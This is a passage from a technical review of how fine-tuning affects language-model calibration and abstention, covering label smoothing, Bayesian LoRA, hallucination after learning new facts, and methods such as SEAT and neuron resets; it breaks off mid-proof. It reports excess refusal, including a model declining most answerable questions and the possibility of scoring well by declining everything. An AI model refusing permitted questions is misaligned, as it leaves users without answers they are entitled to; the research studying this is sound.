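$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With label smoothing at β = 0.1 and four options, the target probability is 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each wrong one. The loss is lowest when the right answer's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.925/0.025) ≈ 3.6. With ordinary targets, which give the right answer 100%, a larger lead always lowers the loss.

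In a language model, *K* is the vocabulary size. With 128,000 tokens, each wrong token's target probability is below one in a million, and the best logit lead for the correct token is about 14. A lead of 14 between two answer letters still means near certainty, so the final target does little to limit confidence in a multiple-choice answer. Smoothing must therefore help mainly through its effect during training. Huang and colleagues show that the smoothing term roughly penalizes the average distance between the largest logit and all the others, which slows the growth of that distance long before it reaches the limit of about 14.

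They fine-tuned three models on three collections of instructions and answers, then measured calibration on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | Instruction data | ECE, ordinary targets (%) | ECE, smoothed targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| | Tulu 3 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| | OpenHermes | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| | Tulu 3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
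| | OpenHermes | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 34.3 | 12.5 |
| | Tulu 3 | 34.1 | 2.0 |
| | OpenHermes | 35.3 | 1.6 |

Smoothing changed accuracy on MMLU by about one point at most. This result is compatible with CogCalib's finding that a penalty on every question lowers accuracy, because the two experiments tested different things. The instruction data didn't consist of MMLU questions, so MMLU accuracy depended mostly on what the models already knew. CogCalib's models had to learn the task they were tested on.

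The choice of instruction data also mattered. With ordinary targets, Llama3-8B had an ECE three times as high after Alpaca as after OpenHermes.

Smoothing helped less with smaller models that have large vocabularies. Among Llama 3 models, the benefit shrank from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion and then to 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of a model's predictions. If the weights and features are limited in size, a model with short feature vectors can produce only moderate logits. It therefore can't concentrate its probability on one token when the vocabulary is large. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence.

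Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this account well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and fairly short feature vectors, yet it was the most overconfident model and gained the most from smoothing. The researchers attribute this to a built-in function that caps its logits. But a cap keeps logits small, and their own bound implies that small logits should make overconfidence harder.

Memory is a more practical limit on label smoothing. Some implementations of log loss save memory by keeping only the correct token's logit, but label smoothing needs the logits for the whole vocabulary. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma's vocabulary, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients. The researchers' version used about 1.2 gigabytes and was faster.

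### Averaging over many possible LoRA weights

Many settings of a model's weights usually fit a small dataset equally well but give different answers to new questions. Ordinary fine-tuning produces only one of these settings, while Bayesian methods estimate a distribution over the weights and average the predictions of networks drawn from it.

Suppose five such networks answer a two-option question, and their logit margins in favor of option A are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Averaging their probabilities gives A a confidence of 98%. On a less familiar question, the margins might be −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The average margin is still 4, but the average probability is only 77%. Dividing the average margin by a single temperature would give A the same confidence on both questions.

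Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, a different team from CogCalib's, learn the distribution during fine-tuning. LoRA adds a product *BA* to each frozen weight matrix. BLoB keeps *B* as ordinary numbers but gives each entry of *A* a mean and a standard deviation, and minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid A, B)\bigr] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(A)\,\Vert\,P(A)\bigr)$$

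The first term is the usual loss on the training data 𝒟, averaged over random draws of *A* from its distribution *q*. The second is the KL divergence of *q* from a broad prior *P* centered at *A* = 0, where *BA* is zero and the model is the original one. The weights therefore stay uncertain unless the data constrain them. BLoB answers a question by drawing *A* ten times and averaging the ten sets of probabilities.

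Unlike BLoB, which changes the training itself, Laplace-LoRA adds the distribution after training. It takes an ordinary LoRA and places a Gaussian around the trained weights, with covariance (*F* + λ*I*)⁻¹. *F* is the Fisher information, which is large for weights that strongly affect the outputs, and λ comes from the prior. With λ = 1, a weight with a Fisher information of 100 gets a standard deviation of about 0.1, and one with 0.01 gets almost 1.

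The BLoB researchers compared the methods on Llama2-7B. The column for mean weights shows BLoB without any sampling at test time.

| Training set | Plain LoRA, ECE (%) | Laplace-LoRA (%) | BLoB, mean weights (%) | BLoB, ten samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 29.8 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 | 16.3 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Winogrande, medium | 20.6 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
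| OpenBookQA | 12.6 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA, average of four shifted tests | 22.5 | 9.8 | 15.7 | 10.8 |

With ten samples, BLoB's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of plain LoRA's on the six training tasks. Average ECE across these tasks was 18.1% for plain LoRA, 12.1% for BLoB using only its mean weights, and 5.1% for BLoB using ten samples. Slightly less than half of the reduction in ECE therefore came from training with random weights, and the rest came from averaging over samples at test time.

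Laplace-LoRA did about as well as BLoB under distribution shift but was erratic elsewhere. On ARC-Easy its accuracy was 80%, so overconfidence could account for an ECE of at most 20%. Its ECE was 33%, which means it had become strongly underconfident.

The column for plain LoRA also shows how much repetition matters. Every run lasted 5,000 steps of four questions each, about 30 passes over the small Winogrande set but only about two over BoolQ. ECE was nearly 30% on Winogrande and 3% on BoolQ. BoolQ was also one of the easier tasks, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

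### Is the Bayesian machinery worth its cost?

The BLoB experiments didn't include temperature scaling. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) added it to a comparison on newer Qwen3 models. On OpenBookQA, plain LoRA with a fitted temperature was competitive with BLoB at every model size. On Winogrande, Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates when there were few training examples, but the results of all methods converged as the training set grew.

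Drawing ten samples requires running the whole network ten times for each question. Laplace-LoRA avoids these repeated runs but needs far more memory than the other methods, and its memory use grows quickly with model size. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier is probably better off collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature.

The researchers see a stronger case for Bayesian methods when the original model contains little information about the subject and labels are scarce. In one experiment, a model repeatedly selected ten plots of mathematical functions for a person to label. Most of the Bayesian methods had lower log loss than plain LoRA. In another experiment, the researchers added heavy noise to medical images. Plain LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB and similar methods became less certain, though temperature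 scaling again did about as well.

Newer variants try to use fewer computing resources. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, its method reduced ECE by up to 84% and took about 1.2 times the computing resources of ordinary LoRA to train. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places the randomness in LoRA's ranks instead of its individual weights. A LoRA of rank 8 is a sum of eight simple components, and the method randomly switches some of them off, which leaves far fewer random quantities to model.

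### When fine-tuning improves calibration

Fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities much better. Samplawski and colleagues measured accuracy and log loss before and after plain LoRA on several tasks:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 → 91.8 | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| Winogrande, small | 51.1 → 76.0 | 1.66 → 2.61 |
| Maths problems with diagrams | 50.2 → 51.3 | 1.75 → 4.76 |
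| Questions about medical scans | 78.9 → 89.2 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| Logic circuits | 38.7 → 84.2 | 2.01 → 0.29 |
| Matching plots to equations | 67.3 → 96.6 | 1.92 → 0.09 |

Log loss reflects both accuracy and calibration. On Winogrande, a model that always gave each option a 50% probability would have a log loss of 0.69. The fine-tuned model was right 76% of the time but had a log loss of 2.61, so it must have been extremely confident in some of its wrong answers. On the last two tasks, the model learned a skill that carried over to new examples, and its high confidence was mostly justified.

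Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They trained two Ministral 3 models to predict whether a reader of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, would like or dislike a comment. The input included between 3 and 72 of the reader's earlier reactions, but not the article under discussion. They trained the models for one epoch on 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers and tested them on 13,759 cases from 783 other readers.

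| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0 | 6.4 | 0.248 |
| 3B, original | 49.1 | 16.5 | 0.281 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9 | 0.9 | 0.188 |
| 8B, original | 53.6 | 20.0 | 0.294 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8 | 0.6 | 0.162 |

The original 8B model was nearly as confident when wrong (72%) as when right (75%). After fine-tuning, its confidence was 66% when wrong and 78% when right. The fine-tuned model therefore did not get its low ECE by always reporting the average. About 61% of all reactions were likes, so always giving "like" a probability of 61% would produce a Brier score of about 0.238. The fine-tuned model's score was much lower.

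These conditions are almost the reverse of those in the question-answering experiments. People's reactions are noisy, so nearly identical cases have different labels, and log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of each label. The model could push its training loss much lower only by memorizing individual reactions, and one epoch over so many cases gives it little chance to do that. The test readers came from the same site as the training readers, so the model's error rate was about the same in training and in the test.

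The result also agrees with CogCalib's main finding. The original 8B model was right only slightly more than half the time, so few of the training cases were "known" to it. But the experiment does not show whether the result holds for other sites or subjects, and Schwager and colleagues call reliable confidence on out-of-distribution data an open challenge.

Fine-tuning may also raise confidence for a good reason, when a model already has the knowledge but handles the answer format badly. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained models to answer Arabic reading questions with a single digit. For one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, average accuracy on six other languages rose from 45% to 79%, and its probabilities became more concentrated on the right answers. Its accuracy in French rose by 33 points, so the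 model had evidently learned the format rather than anything about Arabic. The researchers didn't report ECE for these models.

### Results depend on the confidence score

Nearly all the calibration figures above come from the probabilities of short answers. Many applications use other scores, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* shows that the same training can affect them differently. It covers twelve scores on six models, from the small BART-Base to Qwen2.5-14B. Some scores use token probabilities, and others measure how much the model's answers vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

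The paper judges each confidence score by how well it ranks outputs by quality. It discards the outputs with the lowest confidence first and tracks the average quality of the rest. A result of 1 matches a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. This measure fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The score that worked best also changed during training. For translation with Qwen2.5-14B, the ratio between the probabilities of the best candidate and a lower-ranked one worked well in the first epochs, but the summed probability of the top candidates worked better later. The ranking of the scores also shifted considerably with the number of training examples (100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000).

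The paper's best-known result, 112 declines and 104 gains after fine-tuning, is less reliable. Two of the scores are average token probability and average token entropy. A model with high token probabilities nearly always has low entropy, so the two scores should improve or decline together. Instead, they changed by similar amounts in opposite directions in all 18 combinations of model and task. For BART-Base on question answering, one gained 0.63 and the other lost 0.64. The most likely explanation is that the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence, which would turn gains into losses and vice versa. Several other scores show the same pattern of opposite changes, which alone would produce a nearly even split between gains and declines.

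Average token probability doesn't have this problem. Its ranking of outputs improved in 13 of the 18 combinations and declined in five, four of which were maths tasks. The headline figures may therefore understate how often fine-tuning improves ranking. These comparisons also start from models that were not yet doing the task properly. Between the first and last epochs, there was a statistically significant decline in only two of 216 combinations.

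*Confident in a Confidence Score* also reports that fine-tuning tended to make probability-based scores overconfident and consistency-based scores underconfident. A test showing that a training method preserves calibration therefore applies only to the score, number of epochs and amount of data tested. For example, developers who measure confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree can't rely on CogCalib's low ECE, which was measured on answer probabilities. They would have to test the agreement score on the checkpoint they intend to release.

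## Teaching a language model new facts

Developers often fine-tune a language model to teach it information missing from its pretraining data, such as recent news or a company's records. The training examples look like ordinary questions and answers, but the model has no basis for the answers and can only memorize them. Afterwards it may get facts wrong that it used to get right. It may also answer questions it used to decline, as the two fine-tuned copies of Llama did when asked about Kevin Farrell's announcement.

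### Unknown facts are slow to learn and harmful once learned

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the common conjecture that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model without chat training, and 12 kinds of short factual questions, such as where a place is.

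The researchers asked the model each question with ten different prompts to find out what it already knew. For each prompt they recorded its top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. The model never gave the right answer to 36% of the questions, which the researchers labeled unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

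The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm, since deleting them left accuracy nearly the same. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and the unknown examples had lowered accuracy considerably. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

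$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and each *N* is the number of examples of that type that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower the score by about 4.2 points. The measured score also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% at the last, although the researchers fitted the formula to runs that included this one.

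Training sets of a single type show the damage more clearly:

| Original model's answers to the training questions | Test accuracy, best checkpoint → 50 passes (%) | Accuracy on well-known facts, best checkpoint → 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Only random samples sometimes right | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
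| Never right | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After memorizing only facts it hadn't known, the model gave wrong answers about almost half of the facts it had known well. It also did worse on seven kinds of question absent from training, though the effect was less than half as large. The best training questions were those the model sometimes got right, not the easiest ones.

Stopping early or deleting unknown examples avoids most of the damage, but neither helps a developer who wants to teach the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training didn't lower that accuracy. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

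### The guess a model learns

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an account of what the false answers will look like. A model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best guess that ignores the question is

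$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

where *y*ᵢ is the training answer to question *i*. The solution is the distribution of the training answers themselves. If 40 of 100 unfamiliar questions have the answer B, the guess gives B a probability of 40%. Kang and colleagues propose that the model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

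Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice training sets that differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions. In one set, those answers were spread evenly over A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. On familiar questions, both models favored the right answer.

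On open-ended trivia questions, a model trained on the true answer to every question invented answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that response more often instead. The "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. When the researchers used the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

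Training with rewards gave the same pattern. If a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, a random choice among four options earns −1.75 points on average. Models learned to guess when they lost 3 points for abstaining and to abstain when they lost none.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which fine-tuning examples most affect how often a model abstains, used those estimates to select 2.5% of the training set, and rewrote the selected examples' answers. Four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters declined more unanswerable questions when the answers were rewritten as refusals, and fewer when they were rewritten as direct answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect, and deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. These results support Kang and colleagues' account only indirectly,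 because the examples were selected for their influence rather than their unfamiliarity.

### A habit of answering or damage to stored facts

These results suggest that the model learns to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, because every training example rewards answering, even about unfamiliar facts, and none rewards declining. If this were the whole explanation, any set of unknown facts would do about the same harm.

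In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn many new facts with little loss of accuracy on facts it already knew. They first reproduced the earlier result, in which learning new facts lowered that accuracy, on Qwen and Llama models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned new ones. They then taught the model which country various invented places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points.

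Names between these extremes did intermediate harm. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss grew from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names' internal representations became more like those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which each name has a key *k* and each answer has an output direction *u*. A training step of size η on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old name by

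$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\ k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where *ū* is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys.

The formula predicts the order of the four results but not their sizes. In the full theory, harm grows with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap. Given the similarities measured at the model's last layer, the theory predicts that a million codes should do more harm than 10,000 city-like names, but they did less. The researchers describe the theory as qualitative.

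The experiment is strong evidence that much of the lost accuracy comes from interference between similar facts. It is weaker evidence about abstention, because it tested questions the model had known the answers to, not questions it should abstain from. A habit of answering could still explain why the model abstains less often.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found another change that may contribute to both kinds of damage. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented biographies. When all the training facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer also fell. An answer that depends less on the name depends more on the wording of the question, as it would if the model had learned to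 guess.

Both studies suggest ways to prevent the damage. Dang and colleagues found that new facts did much less harm when the training set also contained known facts of the same type. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training restored attention to the names and reduced the errors.

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the answer format, froze a copy as the teacher, then penalized the KL divergence from the teacher while training on known and new facts together. This reduced the loss of accuracy on other known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without self-distillation. Final accuracy on those known facts was 91%, compared with 78% to 84% for LoRA, weight decay and penalties on weight changes. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that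 constraining outputs can work better than constraining weights.

If the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, a developer can train only its attention layers. Trained this way, Qwen learned the answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on the Alpaca instruction data. Factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

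### How models stop declining

Shen and colleagues tested whether models still decline questions they can't answer after being fine-tuned on new facts. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of unknown facts: contracts between invented companies (PISTOL), biographies of invented authors (TOFU), and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked 187 questions about imaginary things, such as the rules of the sport "ftszeqohwq". The original models declined such questions. After full fine-tuning on any of the three sets, both models reproduced the new facts perfectly but properly declined none of the 187 questions.

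To look for a cause, the researchers compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a question. They took the final-layer activations at each question's last token and plotted them in two dimensions. In the original Llama, questions about well-known facts and questions about invented companies and authors formed separate groups. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the groups overlapped, and questions about the invented authors, which the model had never seen, had activations similar to those of questions it could answer. LoRA also reduced the separation between the groups.

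Shen and colleagues relate this shift to abstention with a bound. Let *h*(*Q*) be the final activation for question *Q*, and let *W* be the matrix that turns it into logits. Let *S* be a score from 0 to 1 for the model's tendency to abstain, computed from the logits, and let EA be its average over questions the model should decline. If *S* can change by at most *L* per unit change in the logits, then

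$$|\mathrm{EA}(\theta)-\mathrm{EA}(\theta_0)| \;\le\; L\,\lVert W\rVert\;\mathbb{E}_Q\,\lVert h_\theta(Q)-h_{\theta_0}(Q)\rVert$$

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the fine-tuned ones. Suppose *L*‖*W*‖ is 0.5. If the activations move by 0.1 on average, abstention can change by at most 0.05. If they move by 10, the bound is 5, which tells us nothing, because the score can't change by more than 1.

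So the model can't lose much of its abstention unless its activations move, but they could also move a long way in directions that don't affect refusals. The bound doesn't identify which directions do affect them, or show that the observed movement caused the invented answers. As written, it also assumes that fine-tuning leaves *W* unchanged, and it covers only the next token, not a whole reply.

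### SEAT's two parts

SEAT, short for Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning, tries to limit this movement without using examples of refusals. Its first part trains a random 20% of the weights and freezes the rest:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The mask *m* has a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each frozen one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

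The second part makes a copy of each training question with an invented name in place of its subject. On these copies, the fine-tuned model should respond as the original would:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\bigr)$$

Here *x̃* is an altered question, and the researchers set γ to 1.

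Suppose a training question asks for the address of Wnzatj SAS in a contract, and the answer is 941 Tncnje Way. The altered copy asks the same about "Qelvor SAS". The original model knows nothing about Qelvor, so suppose it starts a refusal with probability 90% and an answer with probability 10%. If training on Wnzatj has lowered the probability of a refusal for Qelvor to 20%, the KL term is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

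If the model still starts a refusal 85% of the time, the KL term is only 0.01. The task loss rewards giving the address for Wnzatj, and the KL term rewards declining for Qelvor. The model can do well on both only if its response depends on the name. Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts weakens this dependence.

In a real case, the researchers asked each model for the delivery address in a contract that was not in the training data. The fully fine-tuned model answered "953 Aupudl Street". This address is in the same style as the invented ones, as Kang and colleagues' account would predict. A model with only the sparse updates gave an address in Brussels. The SEAT model replied that it had no information about the contract.

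### How well SEAT works

Twenty people judged whether each reply admitted a lack of knowledge and showed an understanding of the question. The table gives the share of replies that met both conditions:

| Method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
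| LoRA | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Replay of abstention examples | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SEAT | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All of these methods learned the new facts almost perfectly. R-tuning, which teaches a model to express uncertainty, scored below 0.2 throughout. Replay, which mixed in questions that the original model couldn't answer as examples of abstention, was the only other method that preserved most refusals in most cases. However, it needs suitable questions, and its success varied with the model and the facts.

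The human judgments may slightly overstate SEAT's performance. In one published example, the judges accepted a long reply about who would "typically" choose a shipping method, although their instructions ruled out vague hedging. For Llama on the contracts, a simpler count of common refusal phrases gave SEAT 0.84 and replay 0.79, a much smaller gap than the 0.95 and 0.81 from the human judgments. SEAT still had a clear lead by this count on the other five combinations of model and dataset.

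Both parts of SEAT contribute to its score. With Llama on the contracts, the KL term alone scored 0.63, sparse updates alone 0.81, and the two together 0.95. Choosing the trainable weights more carefully raised the score for sparse updates alone to as much as 0.91, but made no difference when the KL term was also used.

It's less clear why sparse updates help. Shen and colleagues prove that freezing weights lowers the limit on how far one training step can move the activations if the learning rate stays the same, but in their experiments they doubled the rate for Llama and tripled it for Qwen. A random 20% of the weights carries about 45% of the gradient's length, so with plain gradient steps, these higher rates would move the weights about 0.9 and 1.3 times as far as full fine-tuning does. The proof therefore doesn't explain the result for Qwen. Their measurements of the activations are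 better evidence. In Llama, training fewer weights reduced the movement of activations for unseen questions, while activations for the new facts still moved substantially. Abstention was best with 80% of the weights frozen.

A model could score well on the 187 questions by declining everything. Shen and colleagues checked for this by asking about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the SEAT models recalled 99.1% of them correctly. Llama's score on the harder TriviaQA test also rose from 51.0% to 57.6% after SEAT training on the contracts. Excess refusal is still a real risk. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) used several retrieval methods to put new facts in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, and it declined 72.5% of the questions even when the prompt contained the relevant facts. Their training method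 therefore rewards the model for answering questions about the new facts instead of declining them, and for declining when it would otherwise invent an answer about an unknown name.

The main weakness of the SEAT tests is that they resemble the training. The KL term trains the model to decline questions about randomly invented names, and the 187 test questions are also about invented things, often with cues such as "imaginary". SEAT scored 0.91 to 0.96 when models trained on the contracts were tested on the authors, and vice versa, but the contracts and authors are fictional too. For real people and events, the published evidence is individual examples such as the Kevin Farrell question. Both models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the contracts dataset has just 400 questions, so the results may not carry over to larger models or datasets.

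### Lost knowledge or lost expression

A model that stops declining to answer questions may have lost the ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Or it may still represent that difference internally without using it in its replies, in which case a small repair should be enough.

Models seem to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar subjects before they learn to refuse. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model, that was active for unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan". Strengthening it in the chat version made the model decline almost every question about unfamiliar subjects, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing it greatly reduced refusals. Chat training had apparently connected refusals to a signal that pretraining had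 already produced. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) similarly reports a direction for unanswerable questions that can make a model abstain.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuning preserves a model's internal signal of whether a question is answerable but breaks the connection between that signal and the model's response. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, it declined far fewer unanswerable questions. Yet simple classifiers trained on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned model. Only 60 training steps on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the model's lost tendency to decline.

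The researchers also restored the model's ability to decline questions without further training. They found neurons that mattered for declining but little for HotpotQA, reset them to their original values, and adjusted them to fit the rest of the network. This changed 20% of the parameters and needed 256 examples. The table shows averages over five tests. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

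| Llama fine-tuned on HotpotQA | F1 (%) | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Abstention examples mixed into fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2 |
| Random neurons reset, with adjustment | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.6 |
| Selected neurons reset, no adjustment | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.4 |
| Selected neurons reset, with adjustment | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

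Resetting random neurons gave much of the gain in F1 when combined with the adjustment, so the ability to decline to answer doesn't seem to depend on a small, specific set of neurons.

The model in the second row had a refusal gap of only 5.7 points, so it declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones. On three of the tests its F1 was about 67%, which is what a model would score by declining everything if half the questions were unanswerable. Shen and colleagues reported the excess-refusal check only for SEAT, so some of replay's success in their experiments could also have come from indiscriminate refusal.

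Shi and colleagues' evidence favors the lost-expression explanation but isn't conclusive. They trained the classifiers on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, so the classifiers might detect odd wording rather than the model's lack of knowledge. Fine-tuning would leave the ability to detect odd wording intact. Sixty training steps might also teach the model a new habit of refusing rather than restore an old one.

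The overlap in Shen and colleagues' plots does not necessarily contradict the classifier results, because a plot shows only two dimensions and a classifier can find a difference in any of thousands. The training also differed. HotpotQA consists of real questions, many of which the model could probably answer, while the invented contracts were entirely new. Lost expression is therefore the better-supported explanation for ordinary question-answering data. The question remains open for memorized new facts, and Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that the model's access to some older facts also gets worse.

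### Why new examples helped calibration elsewhere

The CogCalib experiments seem to show the opposite, since Wang and colleagues found that new examples reduced overconfidence and known ones increased it. Kang and colleagues' account can explain much of the difference. On an unfamiliar question with four options, a model that guesses evenly gives each option 25% and is right about 25% of the time, so it is well calibrated. On an open-ended question, the same kind of guess produces an invented name or address. The model may give that answer a low probability, but the reader sees only a plain statement. New examples can therefore improve the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice answers while also stopping it from saying "I don't know".

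The effect also depends on whether learning one example helps the model with others. An elementary science question that a model gets wrong may still teach it something that helps with other science questions, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they removed known examples. Memorizing one invented company's address doesn't help a model predict another's. The length of training probably matters too, because Gekhman and colleagues saw little harm until the model had memorized the unknown facts. By then, new examples can cause logit growth just as known ones do.

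None of these studies measured both calibration on the trained task and abstention on unanswerable questions in the same models, so this explanation is still untested. To test it directly, researchers could train one model on new facts and track its answer probabilities and refusals at each checkpoint.

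## Limiting how far each training step moves the model

SEAT needs extra questions with invented names to preserve a model's old behavior. A developer can instead change only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Prashant and colleagues designed a schedule called FINCH that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. With FINCH, Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors and lost almost no general ability, but its stated confidence still became much less reliable.

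### How much one step can raise the old loss

Prashant and colleagues define forgetting as a rise in log loss on tasks from pretraining. They prove that one step with learning rate η, on a batch of examples whose average loss is *L*, can raise the old loss by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that depend on the network. With a small learning rate, only the first term matters. The proof has three steps:

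1. The rise in old loss is an average over old answers, so it can't exceed the largest change in log probability for any single answer.
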